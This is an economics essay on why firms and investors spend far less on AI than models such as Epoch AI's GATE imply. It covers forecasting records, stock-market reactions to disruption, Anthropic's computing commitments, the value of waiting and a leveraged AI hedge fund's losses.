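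People who underestimated AI's abilities are not necessarily underestimating its effect on growth. The surveyed economists would raise their growth forecast for the late 2040s by only about one percentage point if they became certain of rapid AI progress. Their forecast would be badly wrong only if they were mistaken about how very capable AI affects an economy. Nobody has yet observed an economy with AI that capable, so the record on test scores offers no direct evidence about this.

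Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology, which shows that technology does not always beat expectations. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

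The specialists were closer than superforecasters on AI but further off on both of these climate questions. A test score can improve as soon as a company trains a better model, while cheap hydrogen requires equipment, factories and customers. Much of the economic benefit from automated research would depend on the same slow stages, so accuracy on hydrogen may be as good a guide to how well people can forecast that benefit as accuracy on the Mathematical Olympiad. The tournament also found no link between accuracy on short-run questions and people's views of long-run risk, so a good record on next year's models is little help in choosing whom to believe about growth in 2045.

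### Stock markets and disruption

Investors have a longer record than AI forecasters, because new technologies have threatened whole industries before. In March 2026 The Economist tested how well share prices predict such changes, in an article that Mint republished. It searched American and European share prices from 2005 to 2026 for industries that fell at least 20 percentage points behind the wider market within three months. It found about 80 cases, excluding energy companies, whose shares follow fuel prices.

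The Economist examined past cases in which an industry's shares fell because investors feared structural change. In half of them, the shares stayed down. For example, investors correctly foresaw the damage that Chinese competition would do to European solar companies. In the other half, the shares climbed back above the market within a few years. Tobacco shares did so several times after scares about e-cigarettes and vaping. The Economist concluded that the stock market struggles to price structural change.

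A count of scares that came to nothing does not show that investors misjudged the odds. Suppose an industry is worth $100 billion if a new technology proves harmless and $60 billion if it takes hold. Investors who think the two equally likely will pay $80 billion, a fall of 20%. If they are right about the odds, half of such scares will come to nothing and the price will return to $100 billion. In the other half, it will drop to $60 billion. A better test would be whether people who bought after the falls earned more than the market on average.

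The Economist assumes that each fall reflected fear of a lasting change, but an industry can also fall because a recession hits it especially hard. Industries often fall together in a crisis, so the 80 cases may amount to far fewer independent tests. A result of one half is consistent with a true rate of about 39% to 61% if there are 80 independent cases, but 28% to 72% if there are only 20.

A test that starts from falls in share prices will also miss disruptions that investors noticed late. The Economist gives Kodak and BlackBerry as examples. It also cites Song Ma of Yale University, who found that analysts tend to overestimate the future profits of companies whose patents are becoming obsolete. The share prices of such companies react too little.

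Investors can correctly predict that a technology will succeed but misjudge which companies it will hurt, as they did with electric light. When Thomas Edison began to develop electric lighting in the 1870s, investors moved their money out of gas companies, which then supplied most artificial light. But electric light cost more than gas for years, and gas companies found other uses for their product as it became cheaper. The share of the London Gas Light and Coke Company's customers who had gas cookers rose from 2% in 1892 to more than two-thirds by 1911.

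## Why people who expect fast change do not invest more

The risk of acting too early may help explain why people who expect AI to change the economy quickly do not invest more. Investors who pulled out of gas companies in the 1870s were right about electric light but moved decades too soon. In Epoch AI's GATE model, the optimal global investment in AI for 2025 was about $25 trillion, about 66 times the $381 billion in capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle that year.

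### How GATE arrives at $25 trillion

In GATE, investment in chips, data centres and research increases the supply of computing power, which lets AI take over more of the tasks people now do. Output rises, and the economy reinvests part of the gain in AI. Each year, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest to make a typical household as well off as possible over time. In the standard version, the planner knows that enough computing power will eventually automate every task.

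Epoch AI explains the huge budget by how much full automation would be worth. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would take over much of their work. Suppose full automation is ten years away and would be worth $50 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, getting it a year sooner is worth $50 trillion / 1.05^10, or about $31 trillion today. The planner would therefore spend $25 trillion to get it ten months sooner.

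Epoch AI also modeled a more cautious planner, who undervalued research and thought there was a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. This planner invested about 15% of world output instead of 24%, still far above actual spending.

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub questioned the model's assumption that people and AI will always depend on each other's work to the same degree. He also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies. He doubted that companies spend too little on AI research, because they ignore the dangers that AI creates for everyone else and a race for monopoly profits could make them spend too much. Another outside reviewer, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thought the model effectively ignored AI that is much more capable than people. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than what he considers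 most likely.

Epoch AI does not recommend spending $25 trillion. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which introduced the model, calls a similar result unrealistic and attributes it to the assumption that software can replace all human workers without extra equipment such as robots. The standard settings also produce growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. The model's technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), notes that the model has no competing companies and cannot calculate interest rates or wages, so nobody can check it against market prices. The $25 trillion is best used as a benchmark for what would be spent by a planner who, unlike real investors, was sure that AI would work, could not go bankrupt and cared about everyone's gains.

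### The danger of ordering too much

In February 2026, Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why he was not buying as much computing power as he could if he expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Amodei replied that he was much surer about the technology than about the revenue. He said the geniuses might arrive in one or two years, but customers might take another year or two, or at most five, to start paying trillions of dollars for them. Anthropic has to order data centres a year or two before it needs them.

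At the start of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, after growing tenfold a year since 2023.

| Growth in yearly revenue | Start of 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Fivefold each year | $10 billion | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

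If Anthropic had relied on the first row and ordered $1 trillion of computing power a year for five years from the end of 2027, its revenue with fivefold growth would cover only a quarter of the first year's bill. Amodei said that even revenue of $800 billion would not save the company.

This example shows how confident a company would have to be to place such an order. The figures are what the company would be worth afterwards.

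| Order | If revenue grows very fast | If it grows more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | $1.0 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| Huge | $2.0 trillion | Nothing |
| Huge, but possible to cancel | $2.0 trillion | $0.3 trillion |

The huge order is better on average only if the chance of very fast growth is above 29%. A manager who put the chance at 25%, which is high for something so extraordinary, would still place the modest order. If the company could cancel the order, the threshold would fall to 9%. So if fear of ruin is what holds companies back, they should order much more when suppliers let them cancel or share the losses.

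Patel objected that real geniuses would not have to wait for slow customers, because they could start their own companies or work on AI research. Amodei answered that research has diminishing returns. A laboratory that raised research's share of its computing power from 50% to 70% could train a model only about 1.4 times as large, and might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers. This reply is more relevant to automated research than the bankruptcy argument is, because someone who expected each improvement in AI to speed up the next by a growing amount would want the extra research even at a loss.

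Amodei also argued that the industry was building about as much as his forecasts implied. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this figure would roughly triple each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. The five large technology companies do not seem to be expanding this fast, since Wachter and Wachter estimate that their spending will rise by only 44% in 2027. But these companies are only part of the industry, and forecasts of their spending have been too low three years in a row.

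### What Anthropic has ordered since

Anthropic's commitments since then remain far below the $1 trillion a year of computing that Amodei had ruled out buying. By 10 November 2026 it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027, and payments continue until 2045.

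Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) describes an earlier version of the filing. Of the $895.4 billion then committed, $447.5 billion was due by the end of 2030, including about $70 billion in the first year. That leaves roughly $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, computing costs were 58% of Anthropic's revenue. If that share stayed the same, the company would need revenue of about $200 billion a year to cover these payments. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, so the commitments closely match the company's own forecast rather than another year of tenfold growth.

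Press totals vary because they count different things, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* put the plan at $518 billion or more over ten years, about 80% of which was either non-cancellable or payable even if Anthropic did not use the capacity. The $895.4 billion total excludes $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

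In October 2026, Anthropic's revenue reached a yearly rate of $81 billion, while tenfold growth would have brought it to less than $70 billion. The company had bought too little computing power. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and had to buy another $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. In Amodei's view, an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, when its revenue grew by 144%.

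Growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter. At that pace, revenue would grow 4.7-fold a year, slightly below Amodei's fivefold case, and reach just under $500 billion at the end of 2027. An order for $1 trillion a year would still have bankrupted the company, so Amodei's caution looks justified even after a year of unusually fast growth.

### The value of waiting

Even a company in no danger of bankruptcy can gain by delaying a purchase it cannot undo. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and will be worth $160 billion if demand is strong or $50 billion if demand is weak. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the company will learn which is true in a year. The centre's average value is $105 billion, so building now gains $5 billion on average.

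A company that waits will build only if demand is strong, so it has a 50% chance of a $60 billion gain one year from now. That is an average gain of $30 billion, worth about $26 billion today at a 15% discount rate. Building now is profitable, but waiting is about five times as profitable, so the company can be optimistic about AI and still wait a year to build.

Competition reduces the value of waiting. If rivals would take much of the market during the delay, a data centre built next year might be worth only $110 billion even with strong demand. Waiting would then be worth $4.3 billion, less than building now. The large technology companies spend as though delay would be costly, which suggests that the value of waiting explains their behaviour less than it explains the behaviour of pension funds or manufacturers, which have no AI market to lose.

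The cautious planner in GATE also learns over time, and uncertainty lowers its investment by only about a third. Uncertainty therefore leaves most of the investment gap unexplained, at least for a decision-maker who cannot go bankrupt.

If companies value the chance to wait, they should pay for contracts that let them change their minds, and their orders should jump after good news. Anthropic's contracts partly fit this pattern. About $214 billion of its commitments, or 24%, are subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. It can leave its agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from March 2027. Anthropic's purchase commitments, one part of the total, rose from $55 billion to $314 billion in the nine months when its revenue grew fastest.

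Suppliers have taken on some of the remaining risk. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which a new company will buy equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic cannot pay, Broadcom will cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion. Broadcom may also lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for lease payments, at an interest rate that rises from 9% to 13% if revenue falls short of expectations. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warns that such guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

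### Chips, power and building time

Nobody could have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. At the middle of Amodei's cost range, that would pay for 2,000 gigawatts of data centres for a year, but he expected the whole industry to build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026. When Patel asked about a $10 trillion order, Amodei first answered that "it can't be produced".

Anthropic told investors that power connections, permits and chip shortages could delay its plans, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). In June, the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres.

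Shortages limit how much people can buy, but they should also raise prices. If investors wanted many times more computing power than anyone could supply, they would bid up the price of chips and of sites with electricity. The premium Anthropic paid for short-term capacity is evidence of a shortage, but it reflects demand from today's customers and not necessarily any expectation about automated research.

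Expensive chips should encourage people to build chip factories and power stations. These take years to finish and last for decades, so they pay off only if demand stays high. Physical limits are therefore a good explanation for low spending in any one year, but not if the same people also decline to fund new factories and power stations for the 2030s. In GATE, building faster costs more, and the planner still spends a fifth or more of world output.

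### Benefits that go to others

A company counts only its own revenue, not the gains to every household that GATE's planner includes. If a company kept 2% of the benefit, close to Nordhaus's estimate for past innovations, it would value the extra year of full automation in the earlier example at about $0.6 trillion instead of $31 trillion. The smaller figure is more than the five technology companies spent in 2025 and less than they plan to spend in 2026.

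Epoch AI found that initial investment in its model barely changed when it allowed for benefits that developers do not capture. The test was narrow because it reduced only the planner's perceived return on hardware and software research. It still counted the full benefit of running the chips, although in reality customers receive much of that benefit too.

If companies hold back because they can capture only part of the benefit of automated research, governments should spend far more than companies do, since they should care about the whole benefit. But public programmes such as the US government's Genesis Mission are far smaller than company investments. Officials who expected automated science to transform the economy would need some other reason to hold back. Epoch AI adds that investors may also expect governments to restrict the use of AI or to tax unusually high profits from it.

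### The difficulty of betting against the market

People who think investors underestimate AI can try to profit by trading on that view. Their trades would push prices towards the right level, but several obstacles make this difficult.

In a simple example, a household expects an AI boom in ten years to raise real interest rates to 8% and triple its income. It borrows $300,000 for 30 years at a fixed real rate of 4.5% and keeps the money in deposits that pay 3%. Until the boom, the household loses $4,500 a year, or $45,000 in total. Afterwards it gains $10,500 a year, or $210,000 over the remaining 20 years. But with γ = 1, tripling the household's income makes each extra dollar worth only a third as much to it, so the $210,000 is worth only as much as $70,000 would be before the boom.

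A household certain of the boom comes out slightly ahead, but one that gives it a 50% chance loses on average, because half of $70,000 is less than $45,000. This is true even if the household can repay the loan early when no boom comes. Few lenders would let a household borrow enough to matter, since they lend against present income. Investors may also be unable to collect a payoff, because humanity is extinct or the people who owe the money have gone bankrupt.

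Professional investors can borrow more, but their clients are impatient. Suppose a fund's bet on a boom loses 3% a year for ten years and then quadruples. The fund would return 11.4% a year over the whole period, but a client who withdrew after three years would have lost almost 9% and seen no sign that the manager was right.

The best-known fund to bet on fast AI progress is Situational Awareness, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded in 2024. That June he had published a long essay arguing that governments, businesses and investors underestimated how quickly AI would transform the economy (Buchwald, 2026, *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*). The fund bought shares in companies that supply chips, data centres and power, and bet against industries it expected AI to harm. It gained 47% in the first half of 2025, when the S&P 500 gained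 6% (PYMNTS, *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*).

| Period | Return after fees |
|---|---|
| 2025 | +193% |
| January to June 2026 | +439% |
| July to September 2026 | −65% |
| January to September 2026 | +88.5% |

Someone who invested at the start of 2025 had about 5.5 times their money by September 2026, while someone who invested at the end of June 2026 had lost almost two-thirds of theirs. The figures for 2026 come from IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026), and the one for 2025 comes from Aktiencheck's *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026).

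Borrowing caused most of the damage. The fund held about four dollars of shares for each dollar of its own capital. A fund with $100 of capital and $300 of loans loses $68 if share prices fall 17%, leaving $32 of capital to support $332 of shares. Lenders then demand that the fund provide more collateral or sell shares. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, the fund sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a larger rival, at a steep discount on 30 July, just before some of them recovered. Aschenbrenner later told his investors that being too early is the same as being wrong.

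Aschenbrenner went back into AI shares without borrowing. According to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026), every holding in his fund's filing for the end of September fell in the following weeks, and one lost 58% in October. He still calls Anthropic "shockingly cheap". The fund projects that Anthropic's revenue will reach a yearly rate of $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under tighter constraints.

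A single fund that became famous for its gains is a biased sample, and it mostly bet on demand for hardware, which can rise without automated research. Still, its history shows that people who expected fast change could find investors and make a lot of money quickly, though they could not safely borrow heavily. If such obstacles distort prices, the distortion should be smallest for AI shares, where a bet can pay off within months, and largest for 30-year bonds. High AI valuations and fairly ordinary bond yields fit that pattern, but they would also make sense if investors expected a profitable AI industry and no economic boom.

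### Disbelief, conformity and inattention

Many people may invest little because they expect little change. Coey attributes economists' low forecasts largely to their belief in production bottlenecks, which is a considered disagreement rather than a failure to notice AI. The survey by Karger and colleagues supports this, since economists who had spent hours on detailed scenarios still expected rapid AI progress to add little to growth. But few of the invited experts finished the survey, so it provides little evidence about those who ignore AI.

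Epoch AI lists three psychological explanations for the gap between GATE's investment figures and actual investment. One is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds are unknown. In the example of the huge order, placing the order made sense only if the chance of very fast growth was above 29%. A manager who thought that chance was somewhere between 10% and 50% might take the middle, 30%, and place the order. A manager who planned for the worst plausible odds would use 10% and refuse.

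Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that things will go on as before, and conformity is the tendency to follow other people's views. Most official and private forecasts of US growth are close to 2%. Conformity could produce such agreement, but so could similar models and data. If conformity matters, forecasters should give bolder answers in private than in public, and many should change their minds at about the same time without much new evidence. *Economists, mobilize*, a blog post by joelbkr, urges economists to help start such a "preference cascade" and argues that so few of them work on AI that newcomers could make important contributions quickly.

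Inattention probably does not explain the prices of AI companies, because their investors react to news about AI within a day. It is a more plausible explanation for the choices of people who rarely think about AI, such as households choosing a pension. Their behaviour should change slowly, and long after the news.

AI researchers may be overestimating how fast AI will change the economy. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, accuses young technologists of too much optimism and mainstream economists of tunnel vision. Moll and Imas warn that software firms may be a poor guide to hospitals and building sites. Their warning applies especially to people who work at AI companies, where research and programming are changing fastest. Amodei, for example, judges how fast AI spreads mainly from Anthropic's revenue, though the company's coding tool is unusually easy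 to adopt.

If insiders generalise from their own surroundings, their forecasts should be accurate for software but too high for other industries. Outsiders who invest less would then have the better forecast, and this would fully explain the gap.

### How to tell caution from disbelief

Cautious believers and sceptics can have the same budget today, but they should respond differently when the risk changes.

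| What to observe | Cautious believers | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Orders when suppliers offer to share losses | Rise sharply | Barely change |
| Computing power for research while customers are waiting | A large share | As little as competition allows |
| Land, power and chip factories for the 2030s | Pay to secure them early | Wait for proven demand |
| Small bets that pay only in a boom | Buy them | Ignore them |

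Anthropic behaves like a cautious believer on the first two. It has signed large contracts that it can cancel or whose losses suppliers share. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), it spent at most 27% of its $8.9 billion computing bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went on training, research and internal use, although customers wanted more capacity than it had. Some of this spending was unavoidable, because a company that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers. If research's share rose further while Anthropic still lacked the capacity to meet demand, that would be stronger evidence that it expects fast change.

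For investors outside the industry, small bets are the most useful test of whether they expect a boom. An option that pays only if long-term real interest rates rise above 6% by 2035 can lose no more than its purchase price, so someone who buys a small amount with cash risks neither ruin nor a lender's demand for repayment. The option's price would still understate the probability of a boom, because an extra dollar would be worth less to investors in one. But if the price rose sharply after a major AI release while long-term real rates hardly moved, investors would be taking the possibility of a boom seriously without betting much on when it would happen.
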